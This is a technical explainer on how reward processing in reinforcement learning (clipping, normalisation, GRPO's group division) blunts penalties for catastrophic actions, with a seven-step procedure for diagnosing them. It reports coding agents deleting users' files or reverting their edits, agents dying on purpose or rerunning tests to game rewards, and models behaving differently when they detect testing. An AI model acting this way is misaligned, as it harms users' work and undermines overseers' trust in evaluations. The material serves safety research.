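PPO without a fear signal never solved the task. Agents with the low and middle thresholds survived somewhat longer but hardly ever reached the goal. Methods that start from a known good policy earn about 0.77 on the same task. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the failures to PPO's weak exploration. The results are modest evidence that an agent can learn to avoid a danger from examples alone, but they don't yet show that it can do so while completing its task.

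The earlier method shortened episodes by almost half. Its danger signal never fell to zero, so the agent received a small penalty on every step, and stepping into the road was the quickest way to end the penalties. Any danger model that gives a small positive output in safe states can create the same incentive when the task offers little reward. A designer can prevent this by setting the penalty to zero below a threshold, or by ensuring that the penalty for ending an episode in a catastrophe always exceeds the penalties the agent avoids by doing so.

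## How clipping and normalisation weaken a penalty

Training code usually changes an environment's reward before using it to update the agent's weights. It may first clip the reward or divide it by a running average, then compress the value estimates, normalise the advantages and limit the size of the final update. Engineers add these steps to keep learning stable, but each can shrink a penalty that was large enough when the designer computed it.

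Multiplying every reward and the penalty by the same positive constant does not change the ranking of actions. A processing step therefore weakens the penalty mainly when it shrinks large numbers by a larger factor than small ones.

### Reward clipping

Suppose the designer halves the per-step rewards in version A, to 0.5 on the safe road and 1 on the shortcut. At γ = 0.9, the safe road is worth 5, the shortcut is worth 6.51 without a penalty, and the threshold penalty is 4.34. A penalty of P = 10 is more than twice what the task requires.

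If the training code then limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1, the pay passes through unchanged and the penalty becomes 1. The shortcut is worth

6.51 − 0.349 × 1 = 6.16

so the crash is part of the optimal policy. Raising P to 10 million would change nothing, because the learner would still receive −1.

With the original rewards of 1 per step on the safe road and 2 on the shortcut, the same clip would cut the shortcut's reward to 1. The robot would then have no reason to take the shortcut, so it would be safe. Whether clipping causes a crash therefore depends on which rewards it cuts.

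DQN, the Atari-playing algorithm, clipped rewards so that one set of training parameters could work for games with very different scores. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that the clipped agent maximises how often it is rewarded instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts the same as eating a pellet. This rarely hurts the score, because many Atari games are designed so that collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy. In *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives tested. A good score is therefore little evidence that clipping has left a penalty intact.

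A designer who has to keep the clip can divide all the rewards by the size of the penalty, P, before clipping. With P = 10, the robot then receives 0.05 or 0.1 per step and −1 for a crash, which makes the safe road worth 0.50 and the shortcut 0.30. But rewards that small can slow learning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained the A2C algorithm on Catch, a simple ball-catching game, at three reward scales. A2C scored 0.993 with the normal rewards but only 0.008, about the same as random play, when they were a thousand times smaller.

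DQN also clipped its errors, meaning the differences between new targets and current estimates. In version A this only delays learning. Every crash gives the same target, so the estimate keeps moving towards it by at most the learning rate each time. In version B, error clipping can hide the penalty permanently. Take a crash probability of 0.001, the original pay and a penalty of 2,000. A step on the shortcut followed by the safe road has a target of 11 if the robot survives and −1,798 if it crashes, so its correct value is 9.19, less than the safe road's 10. With errors limited to 1, a crash can pull the estimate down no harder than a surprise of one point would. The estimate settles where the two forces balance:

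0.999 × (11 − Q) = 0.001 × 1

which gives Q = 10.999. The robot takes the shortcut, however large the penalty.

### Reward scales that move during training

Many implementations of PPO divide each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the return. The division alone does not change the ranking of actions, but the code often then clips the result, commonly to between −10 and 10. This limits the penalty the learner receives to ten standard deviations. If the standard deviation in the half-pay version of the task is 0.4, the limit is 4, just below the threshold of 4.34. The limit rises when crashes make the returns more variable. If the code averages over recent experience only, the limit falls again once the robot has learned to avoid crashes.

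Dividing rewards by a running scale also matters when the agent has an entropy bonus, because the bonus usually stays the same size. With P = 20, the margin in the half-pay task is 5.46, and at a temperature of 1 the robot takes the shortcut in about 0.4% of episodes. If the penalties raise the standard deviation to 10, the division shrinks the margin to 0.55, and the robot takes the shortcut in 37% of episodes. Raising the penalty may then help very little, because it may also raise the standard deviation.

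### Why an unclipped penalty can damage the value estimates

Leaving large rewards unchanged also causes problems. In the Catch experiment, multiplying the rewards by 1,000 reduced A2C's score to 0.002. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain part of the problem. When the targets double, the errors and the weights above a network's lower layers also double, so the updates to those lower layers quadruple. A single huge update can also move a network's weights far from values that worked.

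van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that learned to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into ordinary ones. Every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent worked best with a very small learning rate, which protected it from the outliers but left it learning almost nothing in between. RMSprop, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, gave very similar results.

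Their solution is called PopArt. It trains the network on normalised targets:

normalised target = (Y − μ)/σ

Here Y is the original target, and μ and σ are its running mean and standard deviation. The agent multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ to get a value estimate on the original scale. Unlike clipping, this keeps large rewards of different sizes distinguishable.

Updating μ and σ would normally change the estimates for every state, including states unrelated to the new target. Suppose μ = 5 and σ = 1, and the network estimates a value of 5 for the safe road and 6.5 for the shortcut, so its normalised outputs are 0 and 1.5. The robot crashes and receives a penalty of 60. If each new target counts for 1% of the running statistics, μ falls to 4.35 and σ rises to 6.54. The same outputs now represent values of 4.35 and 14.2, so the crash has increased the shortcut's lead from 1.5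 to 9.8.

PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights w and bias b of the last layer at the same moment:

w_new = (σ/σ_new) × w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

The estimates go back to 5 and 6.5, and the agent then learns from the crash with an ordinary update. In the number-conversion test, normalising without this correction produced large errors after every outlier. PopArt did much better than both alternatives.

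If PopArt gives each new target a weight of β in its running statistics, no normalised target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in magnitude. For β = 0.01 the limit is 9.95. A penalty of 60 gives a normalised target of −9.83, and a penalty of 60 million gives about −9.95, so neither can cause a very large update to the lower layers. The running standard deviation, σ, stores the difference between the two penalties, and PopArt restores that difference when it calculates the value estimates.

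On 57 Atari games, the typical gradient sizes of Double DQN spanned more than six orders of magnitude without reward clipping, but less than two with PopArt. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 games, with a median improvement of only 0.4%, but its behaviour changed. It learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points at once but fewer over the whole game than the clipped agent's safer play. The researchers partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which limited the agent to rewards within a dozen or so seconds.

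*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended PopArt to single agents that each learned all 57 games. Without clipping or PopArt, the agents learned nothing on at least half of the games. In the 2026 Catch experiment, PopArt raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996 when rewards were a thousand times too large, but did not help when they were a thousand times too small.

### Compressing large values

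Another approach passes targets through a function that grows slowly, such as

f(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|)

which turns a penalty of 5 into −1.79 and a penalty of 5,000 into −8.52. *Return-based Scaling* describes transforms of this kind as squashing large errors while leaving small ones alone. In version A they do no harm once the network has learned, because every action has a single outcome and the function keeps values in the same order.

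In version B, the result depends on whether the learner averages the targets before or after compressing them. If it compresses 11 and −1,798 first, then averages them with a crash probability of 0.001, it gets 2.475, which converts back to 10.88. The safe road is worth 10, so the robot takes the shortcut, although the shortcut's correct value is 9.19. Only a penalty greater than 10³⁶ would deter it. Logarithmic Q-learning avoids part of this bias. A network can also predict a probability for each of many possible returns and average the uncompressed returns.

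### The last steps before the update

PPO and similar algorithms update the policy using advantages, which estimate how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Implementations usually subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. If one step in a batch of 2,048 ends in a crash and the other advantages are nearly equal, the crash's normalised advantage is no lower than about −45, however large the penalty. The differences between the other steps shrink almost to nothing, so the agent learns little else from that batch.

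Gradient clipping, which comes last, shortens the gradient for the whole batch to a set limit whenever it is longer. If the limit is 0.5 and a crash produces a gradient of length 50, the code divides the whole gradient by 100, which also shrinks what the agent learns from the rest of the batch. Doubling the penalty then barely changes the update. Large errors in the value estimates can also trigger clipping and shrink the rest of the update, which is how adding a constant to every reward stalled PPO in the cyber-defence experiments described earlier.

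Like error clipping, gradient clipping does more harm when crashes are rare. It shrinks the few updates that contain a crash and leaves the many safe ones unchanged, so the average update gives the crash too little weight. A designer can detect most of these problems only by recording the numbers the learner actually receives.

### Group normalisation in language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by writing text and issuing commands, for example to search the web or edit files. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a common way to train one. The model attempts the same task several times, each attempt consists of many turns, and each receives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, then compares the attempts with one another. For a group of G runs with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of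 run i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

This avoids training a separate network to estimate values, but it also discards information about the size of a penalty. Suppose G − 1 runs receive the same reward r, and one run deletes the user's files and receives r − P.

1. The group's mean is r − P/G.
2. The penalised run is P(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others is P/G above it.
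3. The variance is the average of the squared differences, [P²(G − 1)²/G² + (G − 1)P²/G²]/G, which simplifies to P²(G − 1)/G².
4. The standard deviation is therefore P√(G − 1)/G.
5. Dividing the penalised run's difference by the standard deviation gives

A = −[P(G − 1)/G] / [P√(G − 1)/G] = −√(G − 1)

The penalty P cancels, so a formatting slip with a penalty of 0.1 and the loss of a home directory with a penalty of 1,000 get the same advantage. With eight runs, the penalised run gets −2.65 and each of the other seven gets +0.38. Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G in step 3, gives the penalised run −2.47. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two runs, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards.

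The penalty's size does have some effect if the other runs differ. Suppose four of eight runs complete the task and earn 1, three fail and earn 0, and one completes the task but deletes the user's files on the way, which earns 1 − P:

| Penalty P | Advantage of a clean success | Advantage of a failure | Advantage of the destructive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
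| 2 | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −2.62 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −2.65 |

Raising P from 2 to 100 increases the size of the destructive run's advantage by only a third. It also nearly erases the difference between the advantages for success and failure, so the model learns to repeat its failures almost as strongly as its successes. If all eight runs delete the files and otherwise earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the penalty.

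The division does most damage when the harm is rare. Suppose a model can tidy a folder with a risky command that earns 1 or a careful one that earns 0.9, and the risky command destroys the user's files once in a hundred uses. With P = 1,000, the risky command earns −9 on average. If four runs in a group use each command, nothing goes wrong in 96% of groups, and the division turns the small difference in reward into advantages of +1 for the risky command and −1 for the careful one. In the other 4%, the harmful run usually gets −2.65 and the rest get about +0.38. The average advantage of the risky command is

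0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × (−2.65 + 3 × 0.38)/4 ≈ +0.95

so training makes the risky command more common. No larger penalty can reverse this, because P has already cancelled out of the only groups in which it appeared.

### Variants without the division

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the folder example, the risky command's average advantage becomes −4.95 and the careful one's becomes +4.95, so the model learns to be careful. An older method, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other runs in the group. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) shows that RLOO's advantages are G/(G − 1) times those of Dr. GRPO. If eight runs have equal rewards except that one is penalised by P, that run's advantage is −P with RLOO and −0.875P with Dr. GRPO.

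Researchers proposed dropping the division for reasons unrelated to catastrophes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, explains that a group of runs whose results split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives more weight to tasks the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division cuts the advantages in such a group to just over a third of their size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division also amplifies noise when rewards barely differ. If a grader's scores vary by a hundredth of a point for no good reason, GRPO treats the variation as a real difference in quality.

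The division can help when the only reward is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a harmful one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the success probability p, while GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p. An improvement in p then has a weight of

1/√(p(1 − p))

which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 32 at p = 0.999. GRPO would therefore work harder than Dr. GRPO on a model that is already safe 99.9% of the time. With groups of eight the extra weight is at most about 3, because a group with one harmful run cannot have a smaller standard deviation than 0.33. This advantage disappears once the designer wants some harms to count more than others.

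*REINFORCE++* (2025) normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group. This puts all the runs in a batch on the same scale, so a harm that appears several times in every batch keeps its weight relative to the task rewards. If the harm is too rare to appear in most batches, the problem in the folder example occurs again, with batches in place of groups.

Dropping the division also passes the full penalty on to the later steps, where gradient clipping may still cap it, because an advantage of −1,000 is likely to exceed the gradient limit. A moderate penalty in tasks that often give the model a chance to do harm is more likely to keep its effect during training than a huge penalty for something that almost never happens.

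### Blaming the harmful step

In most of this training, γ is 1 and the reward comes once, at the end, so discounting doesn't shrink a penalty for deleting files on turn 3 of 60. But GRPO gives every turn in the run the same advantage, so the penalty also lowers the advantage of the other 59 turns. Working out how much each action contributed to a result is called credit assignment.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that one wrong command on turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about failed runs with many useful steps.

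Some of this misplaced blame cancels out. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so they cancel for a step that appears in the same situation in all eight runs, which gets −2.65 once and +0.38 seven times. But a harmless step that appears only in the penalised run gets the full −2.65. For example, if the model deleted the files and then honestly told the user, training also makes the honest report less likely, unless the model sometimes writes such reports in runs that score well.

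The original GRPO also distorts the penalty by dividing each run's contribution by the run's length. A run ten times as long therefore has a tenth of the penalty on each word, including the words of the harmful command. *What Broke & Why* notes that this favours long wrong answers and that Dr. GRPO corrects it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to assign credit more precisely:

- GiGPO, as *AgentOPSD* (2026) describes it, looks for situations that recur across runs and compares what the model did in each. AgentOPSD itself compares how likely each turn is according to the model and according to a teacher with extra information.
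- *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with credit for single steps. It sets the mixture for each step by how improbable the model's own response was.
- TRACE estimates a reward for each turn. Tao and colleagues report that this made a model better at long searches and that it learned faster.

These methods are designed to improve task completion, and higher success rates do not show that they prevent rare harms. A destructive command is often easier to locate than the step that made a task succeed, because the command appears in the log. A designer can then attach the penalty to that turn and calculate each turn's advantage only from rewards at that turn or later. The penalty then doesn't affect turns after the command, but it still affects those before it. MONA's one-step horizon also keeps the penalty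 from reaching earlier turns, but it needs an overseer to judge each step.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about destructive coding agents

Coding agents can delete or overwrite a user's work, and ordinary training does little to discourage this. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) says that the company trained codex-1, the first model behind its Codex agent, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and that the model learned to run tests repeatedly until they passed. If the reward depends only on the tests, deleting an unrelated file does not reduce it.

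The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. To correct this, OpenAI used a simulated user during reinforcement learning who made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and gave the agent a positive reward if it had not reverted them by the end of the run. The card does not state the size of the reward or the learning algorithm. With one reward per run, a bonus for preserving the edits has the same effect on the ranking as an equal penalty for reverting them, and under GRPO the two would give identical advantages.

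The simulated user also makes conflicting edits common enough to learn from, like the simulator in version B that raised the crash probability.

OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that the company used the same training set-up for the next model, and it did so again for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds that the Codex software included new instructions for the agent to discuss conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

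The next disclosure revealed a gap in this training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a second test, in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long run without touching the user's. OpenAI had by then begun to train its agents on this task with simulated user work. These are the scores up to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and higher is better:

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own changes perfectly after a long run | Preserves user's work after a long run |
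|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved by 12 points on the first test but got worse on both measures of the second, so what it had learned about conflicting edits evidently did not carry over to cleaning up after a long run. GPT-5.4 improved greatly after OpenAI added that situation to the training, which suggests the new training worked. But the models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with and without the safety reward. Even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of the long runs, although these were deliberately difficult.

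OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), the company's system card gave the rate of destructive behaviour in an internal simulation as 0.019% for the Sol version of GPT-5.6 and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If those are rates per run, Sol did something destructive about once in 5,300 runs. With runs in groups of eight, about one group in 660 would include a destructive run, which is too rare for ordinary training to correct the behaviour quickly.

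After its release, GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder. The users had given the model full access to their computers without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what an agent can change. The model tried to redirect a variable that points to the user's home directory and accidentally wiped the directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and promised extra safeguards. An unsigned summary on the site 0dev says these included more reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour, but the summary is weak evidence of what OpenAI did.

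OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss, in realistic browsing and office tasks. OpenAI credits changes that range from the pre-training data to how it grades runs during reinforcement learning, so the contribution of any one reward is unknown. It also warns that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and that seeing no failures in tests does not show the model is reliable elsewhere.

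## Finding out why an agent keeps returning to a catastrophic action

When an agent keeps crashing after many penalties, raising the penalty helps only if it was too small. Other possible causes are that the agent never receives the full penalty, forgets what it learned from the penalty, chooses the crash at random, or can't tell a dangerous situation from a safe one.

Seven tests distinguish between these causes, starting with those that take the least effort. This order agrees with the advice in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to test the environment before tuning any settings and to check the reward and action logs before changing the algorithm.

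The designer should first measure the share p of episodes in which the agent causes a catastrophe. After a repair, the agent must complete about 3/p episodes without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. If p is 1%, that means about 300 episodes.

### Step 1: Score a crash and a safe run

The designer scripts one run that ends in the catastrophe and one that avoids it, plays both in the training environment, and adds up each run's rewards, discounted by the training discount factor. If the catastrophic run scores higher, the agent is correctly maximizing its return, and the fault lies in the rewards or the discount factor. In version A, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 5, the crash scores 11.3 and the safe road 10, so more training will only make the robot take the shortcut more reliably. The designer can fix this by raising the penalty above its threshold, changing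 γ, or removing task rewards that the agent collects on its way to the crash.

The safe run must be long enough to compare the two routes correctly. At γ = 0.99, the safe road is worth 100 and the shortcut, without a penalty, 19.1. But a script that stops after 15 steps on the safe road scores only 14, which makes the shortcut look better. The designer can let the script run for several effective horizons or add the value of the remaining rewards by hand. If crashes happen only sometimes, the designer needs one run that crashes and one that survives, with their scores weighted by how often each happens.

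The safe run should also be one that the agent could achieve at its current level of skill. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to die on purpose in the Atari game Road Runner. Dying at the right moment let them repeat part of the first level, where they earned more points than on the second, which takes a long time to master. An expert's safe run would outscore this strategy, but a safe run at the agent's own level might not. In that case, the designer can penalise the deaths or train the agent separately on the second level.

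Knox and colleagues suggest a version of the test in which the designer takes a recorded run where the agent misbehaved, changes it as little as possible to remove the misbehaviour, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

They also warn against adjusting the reward until the agent behaves, because the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and length of training used during the adjustment. A bad score in this test is a good reason to change the reward, but bad behaviour alone isn't enough, because any of the remaining steps could explain it.

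### Step 2: Log what the learner receives

If the safe run scores higher, the next question is whether the learner trains on the same numbers. The designer logs the reward after all clipping and scaling, along with the target for the value estimate:

target = R + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

The end-of-episode flag d is 1 if the episode has really ended and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of 50, γ = 0.99 and a next-state value of 100, the target for a crash should be −50. If the code fails to set the flag, the target becomes

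−50 + 0.99 × 100 = +49

The value of 100 often belongs to a different episode. Many training programs restart the environment automatically and store the new episode directly after the old one. *rl-triton* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, points out that the value stored after an episode's last step belongs to the next episode. Without the flag, the agent learns that a crash leads to a new episode.

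If carrying on is worth 100, this error reduces the loss in a crash from 150 to 51. It also makes crashing the better choice in any state worth less than 49. Suppose a robot is stuck in a corner worth 20. Early in training, when a fresh start is worth almost nothing, the robot avoids crashing. Once a fresh start is worth more than about 71, crashing becomes the better choice. The robot has learned correctly from a wrong target, although it appears to have forgotten the danger.

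The opposite error, recording a truncation as a termination (a true ending), can also cause crashes. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used library of environments, counts time limits as truncations. According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard practice is to keep counting future value after them.

Suppose version A has γ = 0.99, and one in twenty steps on the safe road hits a time limit that the code records as a termination. The road's estimated value falls from 100 to

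1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 16.8

which is less than the shortcut's 19.1. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) demonstrated a similar effect on a grid with two goals. The agent learned to always head for the more rewarding goal only when it kept counting future value at the time limit.

Errors in the flags that mark how an episode ended are hard to spot from an agent's score. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) trained PPO on four simulated tasks while altering the observations, actions, rewards and episode endings passed between the environment and the training program. The changes ranged from a single value to every value. On a pendulum task, they recorded every time limit as a termination, and neither of their two checks on the learning curve detected the error in any of three runs. When they replaced every reward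 with zero, the logged return was 0, the best possible score on that task, but the trained policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

Their remedy is to keep one record beside the environment and another in the training program, then compare them step by step. This caught all 585 faulty runs they tried it on and raised no false alarms. On the pendulum, it added a median of 3% to training time.

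Gou and Lu also list faults that others found in real software. Version 0.4.2 of the Tianshou library dropped any reward that arrived while an opponent was moving, so a penalty for a collision caused by the opponent's move would never have reached the learner. In one mode, Gymnasium 1.3 left the first reward out of most episode totals. This fault affected only the log, but it is a reason to check the log against the environment's own record.

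This comparison checks only the rewards passed to the training program, which may clip or normalise them later. A test environment with one state and one action can check the whole chain. Every episode ends after one step with a reward of −50, so at γ = 0.99 the learned value should be −50. If it settles at −1, the code is clipping rewards. If it drifts towards −5,000, the end-of-episode flag is missing, and the learner is calculating the value as if the penalties continued forever. If the code deliberately rescales rewards, the designer has to convert the learned value back to the original scale first.

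### Step 3: Count catastrophes in the training batches

To check whether crashes reach the learner, the designer counts the catastrophic steps in each training batch and plots the count over time.

If the agent has crashed but the count has been zero from the start, the program is not storing the crashes. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, collected faulty programs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. One of these programs left the end of each episode out of its replay buffer, so an agent trained with it would never learn from a penalty on the last step.

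When the count starts high and then falls to zero, the agent can forget what it learned. How soon it forgets depends on the algorithm. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which learns only from recent experience, lost earlier skills after the tasks changed. SAC, which uses a replay buffer, began to lose the first skill only at around step 1.25 million, as the buffer held fewer examples of that task. The study measured parking skill, but penalties for crashes leave the buffer in the same way.

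The fix is to reserve part of every batch for stored catastrophes or to train a separate danger model, as intrinsic fear does. PPO can't simply reuse old crashes because its updates rely on data from a recent policy, so a danger model or fresh practice near the danger suits it better. If the batches regularly include catastrophes and the agent still returns to them, missing data are not the main problem.

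### Step 4: Compare predicted values with measured returns

The designer places the agent at the decision in a simulator, forces it to take each action in turn, then lets it continue with its own policy. The average return after each action should match the action value that the agent predicted. In version A at γ = 0.9 with a penalty of 20, the shortcut is really worth 6.1 and the safe road 10. There are three likely results:

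- **The agent predicts about 6 for the shortcut, and the measured return agrees.** The estimates are right, so the agent must be taking the shortcut for another reason, probably exploration.
- **The agent predicts 12, but the measured return is about 6.** The estimate is wrong. The designer should recheck the flag and the batches, then look for forgetting or overestimation.
- **Both numbers are above 10.** The environment is rewarding the crash more than the designer intended, and the scripted runs in step 1 missed the reason.

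The measured returns must come from the same policy that the predictions assume. Q-learning predicts returns without exploration, so the designer has to switch exploration off. SAC's predictions include its entropy bonus, so the measured returns must include it too. PPO normally predicts the value of states instead of actions, but the designer can estimate an action's value as the reward plus γ times the predicted value of the next state. If crashes are rare, a few dozen runs will probably contain none and make a bad estimate look accurate. The designer then has to simulate crashes deliberately and weight them by their true probability.

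Value estimates in current algorithms can be a poor guide to returns. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) took trained PPO agents for four simulated robots and created many slightly different policies by applying one more update to each agent, using a different batch of data each time. The correlation between the predicted values and the returns these policies earned was 0.74 for a two-legged "cheetah" but only 0.20 for another two-legged walker. The correlations measure how well predictions track changes in overall performance, so they don't show how accurate the estimates are at one dangerous decision. They are still a good reason to measure returns there directly.

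### Step 5: Switch exploration off

The designer sets the exploration rate to zero, or makes the agent always take its most probable action, and counts catastrophes again. If they stop, random choice was causing them, and the designer can widen the margin or reduce exploration near danger. If the catastrophes continue, the agent at least sometimes ranks the catastrophic action highest.

Turning exploration off can also make the agent take the catastrophic action more often. If an agent gives the catastrophic action a probability of 40% and two safe actions 30% each, it takes the catastrophic action 40% of the time when it samples from these probabilities, but every time when it always picks the most probable action.

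### Step 6: Switch learning off

Next, the designer freezes the network's weights and runs the agent. If the frozen agent is safe and the learning agent is not, the updates are making it return to the catastrophic action. If the frozen agent also causes catastrophes with exploration off, its current ranking of actions is wrong, and the designer should return to step 4 or go on to step 7.

One frozen copy is not enough, because the policy may have been unusually good or bad when it was frozen. *For SALE* (2023) showed that performance in a single run can drop sharply between one evaluation and the next, even though training curves averaged over many runs look smooth. Jabs and colleagues found the same instability after only one more update to a PPO agent, with returns varying by a standard deviation of 106 for a four-legged "ant" and 799 for a two-legged walker.

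One source of this instability is that updating the network for some states also changes its output for others, the same side effect that causes forgetting. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls this side effect churn.

A designer can detect this before a crash by recording a fixed set of states near the danger and logging the probability of the catastrophic action in each one after every few updates. If the probability keeps rising and falling, the simplest fix is to stop training and deploy a frozen copy that has passed the tests. If the agent has to keep learning, it needs a steady supply of catastrophic examples, and a lower learning rate may help.

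### The Pong experiment

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues combined the tests in steps 5 and 6. Their agent played Pong, an Atari version of table tennis, and they counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. The penalty was 46 more than the best score their agents achieved, so no gain in score could make up for a catastrophe. The learning algorithm, A3C, received unclipped rewards, so reward clipping could not explain the catastrophes either.

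The agent mastered the game but kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues measured how often it did so with learning on and off, and with the agent either choosing at random according to its policy or always taking its most probable action. A safeguard intercepted each attempt, so the rates count attempts:

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode | Standard error |
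|---|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Most probable action | On | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Random | Off | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Most probable action | Off | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the ordinary agent, which made about one attempt every 83 episodes. Switching learning off removed three-quarters of these attempts, and the rest disappeared when the agent also stopped choosing actions at random. Learning therefore caused more of the attempts than random choice did, although the exact split is uncertain given the standard errors.

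Switching off random choice, with no other change, made the agent attempt the catastrophic action more often, about once every 13 episodes. This is probably because an agent that chooses randomly sometimes tries the catastrophic action while its probability is still low, and the penalty lowers that probability again. An agent that always takes its most probable action isn't penalized for the catastrophic action until that action has become the most probable one.

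Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting. They also found that after it had mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action in its policy kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The training data fit this explanation. A3C has no replay buffer and in this experiment updated its network every 20 steps, so at one attempted catastrophic action per 100,000 frames, only about one update in 5,000 would have included a penalty.

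The experiment shows that continued learning brought the attempts back, but it doesn't prove that missing examples were the reason. Noisy updates could produce the same four rates. One could test this by leaving learning on and including some catastrophes in every batch. If the attempts then fell to the frozen agent's rate, forgetting would be the cause. The zero in the last row is also the rate for a frozen policy, and a copy frozen when the probability was 0.3 might have done much worse.

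The later work on parking and churn makes both explanations more plausible. PPO agents still lose skills they stop practising, and updates still change a network's behaviour in states outside the batch.

### Step 7: Check whether safe and dangerous situations look the same

In Pong, the frozen agent avoided the forbidden zone completely, so it could evidently recognise the danger. Other agents may lack the information to do so. Suppose two forks look identical to the robot, but one has the version A shortcut, which leads to a crash, and the other has a safe shortcut that gives a reward of 2 per step forever.

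At γ = 0.9 with a penalty of 20, the dangerous shortcut is worth 6.1 and the sound one 20. If the robot meets both forks equally often, it learns their average, 13, as the value of taking a shortcut. This is more than the safe road's 10, so the robot takes every shortcut and crashes at every dangerous fork. The learning works correctly, and the penalty is large enough to make the dangerous shortcut worth less than the safe road. To keep the robot off the shortcut, the penalty would have to exceed about 37, or about 2,850 if only one fork in a hundred were dangerous. The robot would then also avoid all the sound shortcuts.

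To test whether the agent's input distinguishes dangerous situations from safe ones, the designer records both exactly as the agent receives them, after any cropping or shrinking of images. The designer then trains a separate classifier to tell them apart and tests it on new episodes. If the classifier does no better than chance, the input probably lacks the necessary information. If it succeeds where the agent fails, the information is there but the agent's network isn't using it, and more training examples of both kinds of situation may help.

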